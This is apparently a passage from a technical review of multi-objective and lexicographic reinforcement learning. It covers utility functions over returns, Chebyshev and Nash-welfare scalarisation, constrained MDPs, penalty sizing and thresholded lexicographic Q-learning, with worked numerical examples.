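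The algorithm's weakness is that it gives every action in a run the same score, including actions that had no effect on the outcome. If a cook wastes several steps but gets lucky with the fish, the wasted steps become more likely too. *Multi-objective utility actor critic with utility critic for nonlinear utility function* (2025) lists high variance and low learning efficiency among the faults of this algorithm and a later one.

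A designer can also turn an ESR problem into an ordinary undiscounted MDP on the augmented state by rewarding each step with the change it makes to the utility of the accumulated return. This doesn't contradict the theorem about per-step rewards, because this reward depends on the accumulated return as well as the current step.

### Learning from the utility of averages

For SER, Skalse and Abate outline a method that works with any differentiable utility. Let J₁ to J_k be the policy's average returns on the *k* objectives. By the chain rule, the direction in which to adjust the policy is

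∇*u* = (∂*u*/∂J₁)∇J₁ + … + (∂*u*/∂J_k)∇J_k.

This is the update for a weighted sum, except that the weights depend on the current policy. The agent estimates its average returns, calculates the weights from them, improves the weighted sum a little, and repeats.

Suppose the mine owner wants to maximise the product of the two averages. The weight on each objective is then the current average of the other. If the agent chooses A 80% of the time and C 20%, its average is (8, 2), so the weights are 2 and 8. A then scores 20, B 40 and C 80, so the agent shifts towards C. At an even split, the average is (5, 5) and both weights are 5. A and C now score 50 and B scores 40, so the agent has no reason to move. No fixed weighted sum can single out the even split, but here the weights change to favour whichever objective falls behind.

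This only works if the averages are reliable. A single run gives (10, 0) or (0, 10), neither of which is close to the average, (5, 5). The SER algorithm that Mertens and colleagues use therefore trains a second network to estimate the value vector, then applies the utility to that estimate.

### Chebyshev scalarisation

The smaller-total utility belongs to a family called Chebyshev scalarisation. The designer chooses a reference point **z**, usually a little better than the agent can achieve on all objectives together, and a weight for each objective. The score of a value vector **v** is

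−maxᵢ wᵢ(zᵢ − vᵢ)

so it depends only on the objective with the largest weighted shortfall. With **z** = (10, 10) and both weights equal to 1, B scores −6 and A and C score −10. An owner who must pick a site outright therefore gets B, which no positive weighted sum selects. Murillo-González, Ali and Liu (2026), in *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, note that the method can find any Pareto-optimal solution, whatever the shape of the front. But it can also leave ties that matter. A site worth (4, 9) would score −6, the same as B, although it is better on the second objective and no worse on the first.

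The designer still has to choose between SER and ESR. The coin toss between A and C scores −5 under SER, which is better than B, but −10 under ESR.

Chebyshev scalarisation is hard to train with because only the objective that is furthest behind affects each update, and which one that is can change abruptly. A smooth version lets every objective contribute:

−μ log Σᵢ exp(wᵢ(zᵢ − vᵢ)/μ)

As μ approaches zero, the smoothed score approaches the original score, and as μ grows, it behaves more like a weighted sum. Suppose both objectives run from 0 to 1, the reference point is (1, 1), both weights are 0.5 and the current policy is worth (0.8, 0.2). With μ = 0.1, the second objective gets 95% of the influence on the next update, and with μ = 1 it gets 57%. But too much smoothing removes the reason for using the method. If the mine's values are rescaled to this range, μ = 0.1 still selects B, while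 μ = 1 selects A or C.

Murillo-González and colleagues tested several versions on a ground robot that had to find objects, limit its exposure and explore the area. They used eight sets of weights and five training runs for each. They measured hypervolume, the volume of the region of objective values that a method's results dominate:

| Method | Hypervolume |
|---|---|
| Chebyshev | 0.122 |
| Smooth Chebyshev, μ = 0.01 | 0.125 |
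| Smooth Chebyshev, μ = 10 | 0.200 |
| Weighted sum | 0.199 |
| Their adaptive method | 0.291 |

The original Chebyshev score did much worse than a weighted sum, despite its theoretical advantage. The adaptive method gradually reduces μ during training and raises it when improving one objective would harm another. It also removes the conflicting parts of the updates and estimates each objective's value separately. When Murillo-González and colleagues kept these other features but fixed μ at 5, the result was 0.290, and even μ = 0.01 gave 0.276. When they stopped removing conflicts, the result fell to 0.187. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the other features, with little from adapting μ.

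### Fairness, and a guarantee for ESR

When each objective belongs to a different person, the utility function is a rule for being fair to them. Peng, Tian and Fain (2025), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, use Nash welfare, the geometric mean of the totals:

*u*(**R**) = (R₁ × R₂ × … × R_d)^(1/*d*)

where *d* is the number of objectives. Their example is a taxi that starts in one neighbourhood and has three time steps left. It can serve three rides there, or serve one, drive to a second neighbourhood and serve one more, or drive over at once and serve two. These plans are worth (3, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2). No weighted sum puts (1, 1) first, but Nash welfare gives it 1 and the others 0. Unlike the smaller total, Nash welfare also gives credit for gains to the person who is better off. It scores (4, 9) at 6 and (4, 4) at 4.

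Peng and colleagues restore the Bellman recursion by letting the value depend on the state *s*, the accumulated reward **R** and the number of steps left, *t*:

V(s, **R**, 0) = *u*(**R**)

V(s, **R**, t) = maxₐ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′, **R** + γ^(T−t) **r**(s, a), t − 1)

where T is the total number of steps and P the probability of the next state. The utility enters only when no steps are left. Because the accumulated reward can take an enormous number of values, their algorithm rounds it down to a grid.

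Peng and colleagues prove that the algorithm finds an approximately optimal policy for expected scalarized return (ESR). For a fixed number of objectives, its running time grows polynomially with the number of states and actions. They say no earlier work had given a provable guarantee for this problem.

The number of objectives has to stay small. Suppose a run has 100 undiscounted steps with rewards between 0 and 1. A grid spacing of 0.01 gives about 10,000 values for each objective, which makes 100 million combinations for two objectives and 10¹⁶ for four. The guarantee also requires a smooth utility, for which a small enough change in the totals never causes a large change in the score, so it excludes hard thresholds. The reward for a given state and action also must not be random. The designer would have to rewrite Vamplew and Foale's first example so that chance first takes the agent,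 without any reward, to one of two new states. The next step would always give a reward of (4, 0) from one and (0, 4) from the other.

### When there is no best policy

Some utility functions have no optimal policy. In *An Analytical Study of Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Rodriguez-Soto, Rodriguez-Aguilar and Lopez-Sanchez (2024) set out to characterise the utility functions that do have one. Their analysis covered SER, and Rodriguez-Soto's 2026 paper extends it to ESR.

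Under SER, there may be no best policy even if more of any objective always raises the utility. Suppose the mine owner's utility is twice the average of objective 1 plus the average of objective 2, with a bonus of 10 if the second average is above 4. Choosing C 41% of the time and A otherwise gives (5.9, 4.1), which scores 25.9. Choosing C 40.1% of the time gives (5.99, 4.01), which scores 25.99. The score keeps rising towards 26 as the share of C falls towards 40%, but at exactly 40% the owner loses the bonus and scores 16. Every policy that earns the bonus can be improved, so none is best. A continuous utility avoids this problem for any single starting state in a finite discounted MDP, because the achievable value vectors form a closed and bounded set, and a continuous function always has a maximum on such a set.

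Even then, the policy that is best from the start may not be best from later states. Rodriguez-Soto gives an example with a Chebyshev utility, a reference point of (3.5, 20) and weights of 1 and 1/19. The agent receives (1, 0) on the first step and then chooses between (2, 20) and (3, 1). The total rewards are (3, 20) and (4, 1), which score −0.5 and −1, so at the start the agent should plan to take (2, 20). But if at the second state it counts only the rewards still to come, (2, 20) scores −1.5 and (3, 1) scores −1, so it should switch to (3, 1). An agent that carries the first reward forward in an augmented state still chooses (2, 20).

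Rodriguez-Soto proves that under scalarised expected returns (SER), there may be no policy that is best from every state, even if the utility is strictly increasing and continuously differentiable. Ordinary reinforcement learning relies on such a policy existing. Without one, a designer using SER has to specify the starting state from which to judge policies.

### Learning the distribution of returns

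Another approach to ESR is to learn the whole distribution of future returns for each action, rather than only the average, as ordinary methods do. The agent can then add its accumulated reward to each possible future return, apply the utility and average the results. Chouaki, Beynier and colleagues (2025) draw on such distributional methods to design algorithms that learn action values under ESR.

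Distributions can also help when the utility is unknown, the case that *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues, 2021) addresses. *Distributional Pareto Optimal Multi Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares policies by stochastic dominance. Rodriguez-Soto says one policy dominates another if, for every list of thresholds, one per objective, its returns are no more likely than the other's to all be at or below their thresholds. He cites earlier work for the claim that anyone with a strictly increasing utility prefers the dominating policy.

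The claim holds for one objective but not for two. Suppose one coin toss gives (10, 0) or (0, 10), and another gives (0, 0) or (10, 10). The first toss dominates the second under this definition, because it never leaves both objectives at zero and is no worse at any other pair of thresholds. But if the utility is the smaller of the two totals plus a tenth of their sum, which is strictly increasing, the expected utility is 1 for the first toss and 6 for the second. The test is therefore unsuitable for discarding policies when the designer may want balanced runs.

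### An experiment with toxic exposure

Mertens and colleagues argue that harm can occur on several timescales within one problem. Their example is an imaginary company in which three employees share three tasks involving toxic substances. Each day for 30 days, a scheduler assigns one employee to each task. The tasks have toxicities of 70, 25 and 10, and the employees have skills of 0.75, 0.60 and 0.20. An employee's daily dose is the task's toxicity multiplied by one minus the employee's skill, plus random noise. An employee's daily utility falls steeply around a dose of 25, and the monthly utility falls around a total dose of 400. Both utilities are summed over the three employees.

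They trained one algorithm for each place to apply the utility and used an evolutionary search for a combination of all three, with three random seeds per method:

| Utility applied to | Schedule the algorithm learned |
|---|---|
| Each day | Mostly keeps employees on the tasks that suit their skills |
| Each month (ESR) | Rotates tasks, with everyone near 400 for the month |
| The average month (SER) | Protects employees 1 and 2 and overexposes employee 3 |
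| All three | Gives employee 3 the most toxic task even more often |

The arithmetic supports the point about daily utility. If the most skilled employee always does the most toxic task and the least skilled does the mildest, the three employees' average daily doses before noise are 17.5, 10 and 8. All are below 25, but the most skilled employee receives 525 in a month. The daily scheduler is described as avoiding switches in one passage and as switching in another, so it is unclear how closely it followed this schedule.

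The contrast between ESR and SER is less convincing. Suppose employee 3 always does the most toxic task, employee 1 the middle one and employee 2 the mildest. Without noise, their monthly doses are 1,680, 188 and 120. The paper's formula converts these to utilities of about 0, 0.99 and 1, for a total of 1.98. A schedule that keeps everyone at 400 gives each employee a utility of 0.5, for a total of 1.5. Noise mostly averages out over 30 days, so ESR should favour the first schedule, just as SER does. The ESR algorithm apparently missed its best policy, and the difference between the ESR and SER schedules may come from the training methods.

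Mertens and colleagues conclude that the employer needs more staff or better protection. The numbers support this, because even the most evenly shared schedule gives each employee about 406 a month before noise. But the algorithms sacrifice employee 3 because the utility adds the three employees' scores, so two safe employees can outweigh one who is badly exposed. If the monthly utility were the lowest of the three scores, sacrificing employee 3 would score about 0 and the even schedule would score 0.47.

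## Stating strict priorities and constraints

A dam operator may insist that no amount of electricity justifies any extra chance of a flood. No function that gives each policy a single number can represent this preference, whether it is a weighted sum or something more complicated. A utility function of the averages can represent a constraint, such as a limit on the average flood risk. However, the best policy under a constraint may have to choose actions at random, and no penalty added to a scalar reward makes such a policy the only optimum.

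### Why no single number can represent strict priority

The proof goes back to the economist Gérard Debreu in 1954 (Banerjee, 2018, *On the Representability of a Class of Lexicographic Preferences*). Suppose a function *u* gives every pair (*x*, *y*) a number, with better pairs getting higher numbers and the first objective having priority. For any amount *x* of the first objective, (*x*, 1) is better than (*x*, 0), so there is an interval between *u*(*x*, 0) and *u*(*x*, 1). The interval for a larger amount *x*′ lies entirely above the interval for *x*, because (*x*′, 0) is better than (*x*, 1). Every real number *x* therefore has a separate interval.

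Each of these intervals contains a fraction, and no two intervals share one. But a list (first, second, third and so on) can include all the fractions and cannot include all the real numbers. There are therefore too few fractions for the intervals, so *u* cannot exist.

The argument applies to the mine if the owner may choose sites at random. The average of objective 1 can then be any number from 0 to 10, and for each number in between, different mixtures of sites give different amounts of objective 2. For example, an average of 4 on objective 1 can come with an average of 4 or 6 on objective 2. Banerjee proves that the same difficulty affects some rules that don't put one objective first. If the owner ranks pairs by their total and uses the balance between the objectives only to break ties, no function can represent that ranking either.

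A scalar function can represent a strict priority when the amounts are whole numbers. With *u* = *x* + *y*/(1 + *y*), any amount of the second objective adds less to the score than one unit of the first, so (10, 0) scores 10 and (9, 1000) scores 9.999. The function fails when outcomes are random. An even chance of (10, 0) or (9, 0) averages (9.5, 0), which should rank above a certain (9, 1000), but its expected score is 9.5, below 9.999.

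Another reply is to make the penalty for a flood infinite. Treating infinity as an ordinary score doesn't work, because a 1% chance of an infinite loss would then be as bad as a 50% chance. Rizza (2015) shows that a utility function can represent the lexicographic order if its values come from a suitable number system larger than the real numbers. In such a system, a policy could score 10 + 3ε, where ε is positive but smaller than every positive real number. This is a valid way to write the preference, but a computer would still have to store 10 and 3 separately, as it would for a vector.

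### What remains without continuity

Hausner's theorem (1954) assumes completeness, transitivity and independence, but not continuity, the axiom that strict priority violates. A person's preferences satisfy these three axioms if and only if the person ranks lotteries by the expected value of a vector utility, comparing the expected vectors lexicographically. Someone who accepts the three axioms therefore has either a single utility or a list of utilities in strict priority. The axioms rule out a limit on average risk because it violates independence.

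*A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* derives the theorem by sorting the gaps between options into classes, which determine the order of priority. For example, the gap between a flood and an ordinary day belongs to a higher class than the gap between an ordinary day and one with more electricity.

The designer can rescale each component by a positive number, shift it by a constant, or add any multiple of a higher-priority component to a lower one without changing the ranking of policies. For example, adding five times the flood component to the electricity component leaves the ranking the same, because electricity matters only when two policies tie on floods, and then both get the same addition. But adding electricity to the flood component would let extra electricity outweigh worse flooding.

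*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) states the theorem with finitely many components. This is correct when there are finitely many outcomes, but in general Hausner's axioms lead to infinitely many components, as Nakamura notes. Suppose the operator gives strict priority to avoiding a flood on day 1 over avoiding one on day 2, to day 2 over day 3, and so on without end. This preference satisfies all three axioms, but it needs a component for every day.

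### Strict priorities over many steps

To apply Hausner's theorem to an agent that acts repeatedly, Shakerinava and colleagues add memorylessness, the axiom that past events never change a person's ranking of what may come next. Let *e* be one step and τ everything that follows it. They prove that the utility of the whole run is then

*u*(*e*·τ) = *r*(*e*) + Γ(*e*)*u*(τ)

where *r*(*e*) is a vector reward and Γ(*e*) is a matrix that replaces the usual discount factor. With two components, this becomes

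*u*₁(*e*·τ) = *r*₁(*e*) + Γ₁₁(*e*)*u*₁(τ)

*u*₂(*e*·τ) = *r*₂(*e*) + Γ₂₁(*e*)*u*₁(τ) + Γ₂₂(*e*)*u*₂(τ).

The matrix is lower-triangular, so every entry above its diagonal is zero. *u*₂(τ) therefore doesn't appear in the first equation, and later electricity never affects the flood component. The diagonal entries Γ₁₁ and Γ₂₂ are positive, unless the step makes everything after it irrelevant, in which case the whole matrix is zero. Earlier work on lexicographic reinforcement learning typically assumes that Γ₂₁ is zero too.

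The general theorem doesn't tell a designer how many components to use. Shakerinava and colleagues therefore consider a preference with one infinitely bad outcome. Their Safety First axiom requires that any lottery with some chance of this outcome, however small, be worse than every lottery with none. Combined with independence, it also means that a 1% chance of disaster is always better than a 2% chance. If the preference among safe lotteries satisfies continuity, two components are enough:

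| Outcome | Utility |
|---|---|
| Safe, with ordinary utility *v* | (0, *v*) |
| Disaster | (−1, 0) |

The expected value of the first component is minus the probability of disaster, so the agent minimises that probability first. *Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory* contains a similar, earlier theorem for preferences that are continuous within one set of options and treat everything outside it as incommensurable.

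For an ordinary step in a run, the recursion becomes

*u*(*e*·τ) = (*u*₁(τ), (1 + *u*₁(τ))*r*(*e*) + γ(*e*)*u*₂(τ))

where *r*(*e*) is now a single number, the step's ordinary reward, and 1 + *u*₁(τ) is the probability that the rest of the run is safe. Suppose the dam generates 10 units today. From tomorrow there is a 1% chance of a flood, and if none occurs, later electricity is worth 4. Then *u*(τ) = (−0.01, 3.96). With γ = 0.5, the second component for the whole run is 0.99 × 10 + 0.5 × 3.96 = 11.88, which is 99% of the 12 units that a safe run would be worth. Today's electricity counts for only 9.9 because a run that ends in a flood has utility (−1, 0), whatever the dam generated beforehand. If Γ₂₁ were zero, electricity generated before a flood would count in full.

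### One policy for every starting state

In a finite lexicographic MDP, Shakerinava and colleagues prove that some deterministic stationary policy is optimal from every starting state, provided that the diagonal entries of Γ are below 1. The proof also describes how to find the policy:

1. Solve the MDP for the first objective alone.
2. In each state, keep only the actions that are optimal for that objective.
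3. Solve the smaller MDP for the second objective, and continue in the same way down the list.

Every policy in the smaller MDP is equally good on the first objective, so *u*₁'s contribution to the second equation no longer depends on the policy. The designer can include that contribution in the second reward and use ordinary methods. In one of the paper's illustrations, an agent gives up a high reward in one state because the other direction is safer, but goes where the reward is higher in another state because both directions are equally safe.

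The condition on the diagonal excludes the paper's main case, Safety First, where Γ₁₁ is 1 because a flood tomorrow is as bad as a flood today. The conclusion still holds there if the second objective has a discount below 1. Suppose the lowest achievable flood probability from the current state is 2%, and the operator takes only actions that keep this minimum at 2% on average over the next states. The average then stays at 2% however long the operator continues, so the probability of a flood cannot exceed 2%. Every policy built from such actions is therefore optimal for safety, and the rest of the proof works as before.

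When the top priority is to reach something rather than to avoid it, there may be no best policy. Suppose a robot's strict priority is to return to its dock eventually, and its second priority is work, which earns a reward of 1 per hour with a discount factor of 0.9. Any plan that returns to the dock can be improved by working one more hour first, but never returning is worse than all of these plans.

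Discounting the first objective restores the guarantee but changes the preference. With a discount of 0.9 per day, the operator would prefer a 1.1% chance of a flood tomorrow to a 1% chance today, because the discount reduces the 1.1% to 0.99%.

### Constraints and random choice

In a constrained MDP, the designer sets a limit on risk instead of minimizing it. Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* is the basic reference. In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, Szepesvári (2020) uses Altman's results to ask whether such problems can be reformulated as ordinary MDPs.

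Suppose an agent makes a single choice between a safe action, with reward 1 and cost 0, and a risky action, with reward 3 and cost 1. Its expected cost must not exceed 0.5. If it takes the risky action with probability *p*, its expected reward is 1 + 2*p* and its expected cost is *p*. The best policy therefore takes each action with probability 0.5, for an expected reward of 2. If the agent couldn't randomise, it would have to take the safe action, for a reward of 1.

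A designer might try to replace the limit with a penalty of λ for each unit of cost. The expected score is then 1 + (2 − λ)*p*, which gives:

| Penalty | Optimal choice | Expected reward | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | Risky | 3 | 1 |
| Exactly 2 | Every mix ties | 1 to 3 | 0 to 1 |
| Above 2 | Safe | 1 | 0 |

The right penalty is 2, because an extra unit of allowed cost is worth 2 units of reward. But with that penalty, every mix scores the same as the even mix, including some that break the limit. Szepesvári uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for the mistaken belief that maximizing the penalized reward is enough to solve the constrained problem. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) shows that a wider class of problems, which includes constrained MDPs, cannot be formulated with a reward that stays fixed over time.

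A designer who knows the environment can find the best mix with a linear program. Its unknowns are the visit frequencies *x*(*s*, *a*), scaled so that they add up to 1. They must satisfy

Σₐ *x*(*s*, *a*) = (1 − γ)μ(*s*) + γ Σₛ′,ₐ′ P(*s* | *s*′, *a*′) *x*(*s*′, *a*′)

for every state *s*, where μ(*s*) is the probability of starting there. In other words, the agent can be in a state only because it started there or arrived from another step. The objective and the limits are both weighted sums of these frequencies, so standard software can solve the problem. Dividing *x*(*s*, *a*) by the total for state *s* gives the probability of choosing *a* there. With *n* constraints, some optimal policy randomises in at most *n* states, so a single limit requires a coin toss in at most one.

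The best policy may also depend on where runs start. In an example from Szepesvári with two states, left and right, the agent maximises one reward while keeping the average of a second at or above 0. Only the first step counts. An agent that starts on the right gets 1 on both rewards. One that starts on the left can stay, for 0 on both, or move right, for 1 on the first and −1 on the second. If every run starts on the left, the agent must always stay. If a quarter of the runs start on the right, their surplus on the second reward lets the agent move in a third of the runs that start on the left. If half start on the right, it can always move. The best behaviour in the left state thus depends on how often the agent starts in the right state, which never happens in a lexicographic MDP that meets the theorem's conditions.

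Some designers cannot use random policies, because customers or regulators may want to know why the system treated two identical cases differently. Ruling them out makes the problem much harder, since even deciding whether any deterministic stationary policy meets the constraints is NP-hard. Szepesvári explains Eugene Feinberg's proof, which uses the problem of finding a round trip that visits each of *N* towns exactly once. The agent earns 1 each time it leaves home, so under a deterministic policy its return is 1/(1 − γ^*N*) only if it comes home every *N* steps. Two constraints can force the return to equal this number, so a deterministic policy meets both only if it makes such a round trip.

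### Adjusting the penalty during training

A penalty can still be useful if it changes during training. The usual rule raises the penalty when the expected cost is above the limit and lowers it when the cost is below. In the two-action example, suppose the agent fully solves the MDP after each small change. When the penalty is just below 2, the agent chooses the risky action, which breaks the limit, so the penalty rises. Just above 2, the agent switches to the safe action and the penalty falls. The policy keeps switching between the two actions and never settles on the even mix.

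Szepesvári recommends the opposite, changing the policy slowly and the penalty quickly. If the agent takes the risky action more than half the time, the penalty soon exceeds 2 and the policy drifts back towards the safe action, and the reverse happens if it takes the risky action less than half the time. In his simulation of a similar two-action problem, the policy approached the right mix with these speeds and kept oscillating when he swapped them. He observed that nearly all papers using two speeds had chosen the version that oscillates, but said he hadn't seen a complete proof that his own version works.

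Oscillation is less of a problem if the designer saves the policies during training. If half of the saved policies take the risky action, choosing one at random for each run gives the even mix.

Szepesvári concludes that the reward hypothesis is too narrow for problems with constraints. He still favours research on single rewards, because the adjustable penalty lets algorithms designed for one reward solve constrained problems. However, the designer can no longer write down one reward and leave it unchanged.

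### How large a penalty would imitate strict priority

Designers often approximate strict priority with a very large penalty. Suppose one policy pays 1 with no risk of disaster and another pays 100 with a risk of 0.001. If the penalty for a disaster is λ, the safe policy comes first only if

1 > 100 − 0.001λ

so λ must exceed 99,000. If the risk is 0.0001, the penalty must exceed 990,000, and if it is one in a million, 99 million. In general, the penalty must exceed the difference in pay divided by the difference in risk, so it grows without bound as the risks get closer.

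Adding a third policy shows how the formulations differ. Let P pay 1 at no risk, Q pay 100 at a risk of 0.001, and R pay 120 at a risk of 0.01:

| Rule | Choice | Expected pay | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty below about 2,200 | R | 120 | 0.01 |
| Penalty between about 2,200 and 99,000 | Q | 100 | 0.001 |
| Penalty above 99,000 | P | 1 | 0 |
| Risk of at most 0.005 | Q 56% of the time, R 44% | 109 | 0.005 |
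| Strict priority for low risk | P | 1 | 0 |

A finite penalty is enough if the environment is finite and known and only the optimal policy matters. There are then only finitely many deterministic policies to compare, as with the ethical weight that Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues calculate. The penalty is large enough if it exceeds the greatest possible difference in pay divided by the gap between the lowest risk and the next lowest. Shakerinava and colleagues also accept that a simpler scalar reward may suffice for a specific task when the environment is known and fixed.

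If the environment changes, the penalty may become too small. With a penalty of 100,000, P scores 1 and Q scores 0, as intended. But if the agent discovers a new policy that earns a reward of 50 at a risk of 0.0004, that policy scores 10 and is chosen over P. To prevent this, the designer would have needed a penalty above 122,500, and could not have calculated that figure without knowing about the new policy.

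Skalse and Abate's result on strict priority implies that no finite penalty reproduces the whole ranking. For example, suppose the agent chooses R 9.99% of the time and P otherwise. This mixture has a return of about 12.9 and a risk of 0.000999, so strict priority ranks it just above Q. But with a penalty of 100,000, Q scores 0 and the mixture about −87. Ranking this pair correctly requires a penalty of more than 87 million, and mixtures with risks even closer to Q's require still larger penalties.

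Large penalties also make scores noisy. With a penalty of 100,000, a run under Q scores 100 if nothing goes wrong and −99,900 about once in a thousand runs. Distinguishing Q's average of 0 from P's average of 1 would take tens of millions of runs.

In a spatial example from Shakerinava and colleagues, an agent wants a short path to a target, but an unsafe region is in the way. An agent that gives safety strict priority goes around the region, while one that receives a penalty for unsafe ground cuts through it. Whether the second agent cuts through depends on the size of the penalty. If crossing 0.1 metres of unsafe ground saves a detour of 50 metres, any penalty above 500 per unsafe metre sends the agent around. If the unsafe strip is a tenth as wide, the penalty has to be ten times larger.

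A limit of zero on unsafe ground gives the same path as strict priority here, because a completely safe path exists. If every path had some risk, no policy would meet the limit, but strict priority would still select the safest path.

### When risks never tie exactly

The main objection to strict priority is that the second objective may never affect the decision. Suppose a fuller lake always makes a flood slightly more likely. An operator who gives strict priority to preventing floods will keep the lake as low as possible, even if storing water would power a city and raise the risk by only one in a billion. Few people give such priority even to their own survival, since they accept a small risk of death whenever they drive to a shop.

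Estimation error makes this worse. If two policies both have a true risk of 0.001 and the designer tests each in a million runs, the two estimates will typically differ by a few hundred-thousandths. An agent that ranks policies by these estimates will choose between the policies by chance and ignore the second objective.

Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that strict priority is appropriate only when the objectives cannot be traded off, and that such cases may be less common in practice. One possible use they suggest is keeping an AI system inside a sandbox, an isolated environment for running software. The second objective would matter only if many policies had exactly the same probability of keeping the system inside. This is plausible if the first objective is to obey a rule that the agent can follow with certainty, such as never calling a particular function. It is much less plausible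 if the first objective is to minimise the chance of any escape, because almost every action could change that chance slightly. Designers who want a priority in such cases usually relax it by treating nearly equal risks as ties or by ignoring risks below a threshold.

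## Training an agent with strict priorities

A planner that knows the environment can enforce strict priorities by going through the objectives in order of priority and discarding the actions that aren't optimal for each. A learning agent can follow the same procedure, but it can only estimate how good each action is. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) shows how to do this with estimates and when it succeeds.

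### Filtering actions by their estimated values

The agent keeps a separate table of action values for each objective. The entry Q_i(s, a) estimates the return on objective *i* if the agent takes action *a* in state *s* and follows its policy afterwards. To choose an action, the agent:

1. finds the highest value on objective 1 and keeps every action within a tolerance τ of it;
2. finds the highest value on objective 2 among the actions it kept, and again keeps those within τ of it;
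3. continues down the list and picks at random from whatever remains.

Now and then it takes a random action instead, in order to explore. After each step, it updates every table by the rule

Q_i(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q_i(s, a) + α(r_i + γ max Q_i(s′, a′))

where α is the learning rate and s′ the next state. This is ordinary Q-learning, except that the maximum covers only the actions in s′ that pass the filters for all higher priorities. Without that restriction, a dam operator's estimate of future electricity would include electricity from actions that flood safety rules out.

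The choice of tolerance can decide everything. Suppose the estimates in some state are:

| Action | Objective 1 | Objective 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5.00 | 1 |
| Second | 4.98 | 10 |
| Third | 4.00 | 20 |

A tolerance of 0 selects the first action, 0.05 selects the second and 2 selects the third. If the true values behind 5.00 and 4.98 are equal, a tolerance of 0 selects the first action only because of noise, and the agent loses 9 units of objective 2 without gaining anything in return. If the estimates are exact, strict priority requires the first action, so a tolerance of 0.05 violates it. We can't tell which case applies from the estimates alone.

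Skalse and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges to a lexicographically optimal policy under five conditions. The states and actions must be finite in number, and the rewards must be bounded. Every discount factor must be below 1, or every run must end. The agent must try every action in every state infinitely often, while its learning rates shrink at a suitable pace. The tolerance must be positive but smaller than the gap between the true values of any two actions in the same state. This last condition presumably applies only to actions whose values differ, because otherwise it would exclude exact ties, the only cases where a lower objective matters. Even then, a designer can't determine in advance how small the tolerance must be.

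### How small losses add up

An agent can use its tolerance at every step. Giving up 0.02 at each of 50 steps can add up to a loss of 1, which equals the gap between the first and third actions in the table. A tolerance of 0.05 was supposed to rule out a loss that large.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, for any tolerance τ, the loss on objective 1 is eventually no more than τ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.98 and τ = 0.02, the limit is again 1. The same limit applies to objective 2, but the guarantee does not cover lower-priority objectives. Suppose the first action in the table is also worth 1,000 on objective 3 and the other two are worth nothing. Strict priority selects the first action. With a tolerance of 0.05, the second action passes the filter on objective 1 and then beats the first action on objective 2 by enough to eliminate it, so the agent gives up 0.02 on objective 1 and 1,000 on objective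 3.

If the designer doesn't know the scale of the rewards, the tolerance can be a percentage of the best value, and it can shrink during training. Skalse and colleagues also mention storing the values at low precision, so that rounding creates the ties. Rounding is less consistent than a tolerance, though. To one decimal place, 5.00 and 4.98 tie but 4.96 and 4.94 don't, even though both pairs differ by 0.02.

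Kyle Wray and colleagues had built a planning method on the same idea in 2015. The user gives each objective a slack, which is how far it may fall short of the best achievable result. Tercan and Prabhu (2024) write in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* that the method provably finds the desired policy only if the slacks are chosen suitably, and that suitable slacks are generally too tight to express what a user wants. For example, under the limit above, keeping the total loss below 1 when γ = 0.99 means the agent may give up only 0.01 per step. Pineda and colleagues observed the same problem in 2015 and argued that exceeding these limits forfeits the guarantee but can still produce useful policies.

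### Thresholds, and agents that never arrive

Instead of a slack, the user can set a threshold, beyond which more of an objective doesn't matter. Allowing a trip to take up to 20% longer than the fastest possible one is a slack, while allowing it to take up to 30 minutes is a threshold. The agent treats any value above the threshold as equal to the threshold. With a threshold of 4.5 on objective 1, the first two actions in the table tie, and the agent chooses the second because it is better on objective 2. Gábor and colleagues used such a cap for the ass that needs only enough food to survive. Researchers call the resulting family of algorithms thresholded lexicographic Q-learning.

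Tercan and Prabhu found that these algorithms fail at a common kind of task, in which the agent must reach a goal and, as a second priority, avoid bad tiles on the way. Suppose reaching the goal gives a reward of 10, γ = 0.9, and the agent can get there in two moves across a bad tile or in four moves around it. On objective 1, the first move of the short route is worth 9 and the first move of the detour is worth 7.29. Both values are below a threshold of 10, so the agent chooses the higher one and crosses the bad tile.

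Lowering the threshold to 7 doesn't help if the algorithm caps the values as it learns them, as Gábor and colleagues' version does. The last move is then worth 7, and discounting reduces the earlier moves to 6.3 for the tile and 5.1 for the detour. If the algorithm learns uncapped values instead, both moves meet the threshold, but so does walking into a wall, which wastes one move and is worth 8.1. Standing at the wall incurs no penalty, so the agent has no reason to leave. A slack has the same problem, because it must be at least 1.71 to permit the detour, and standing still lowers the value by only 0.9. Without discounting, every action is worth 10, because the agent could always go to the goal later.

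In each of these cases, the estimate assumes that the agent will head for the goal from the next step on, but at that step the agent makes the same choice again. This is why Pitis's agent kept putting off work. Tercan and Prabhu suggest that earlier researchers missed the problem because their second objective was to save time, which pushes the agent to finish.

An earlier study by Vamplew and others found a different failure, which occurs when the agent receives rewards for the thresholded objective before the end of a run. Suppose the agent may incur penalties of at most 10 in a run and has already incurred 8. It treats a route that adds another 6 as acceptable because 6 is below 10, but the total is 14. Adding the accumulated rewards to the state solves this problem.

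Loitering can also occur in planning with a known environment. Zhang, Muhammetkulyyev and colleagues (2025), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max–Sum Costs*, give first priority to the highest cost of any single step in a journey and second priority to the total cost. This suits a robot in narrow passages, where one impassable spot makes the whole route unusable. The state has to include the highest cost so far. Once the robot has taken a step that costs 30, further steps that cost 30 or less don't affect the first priority, so the robot can circle forever to avoid a step to the goal that costs more than 30.

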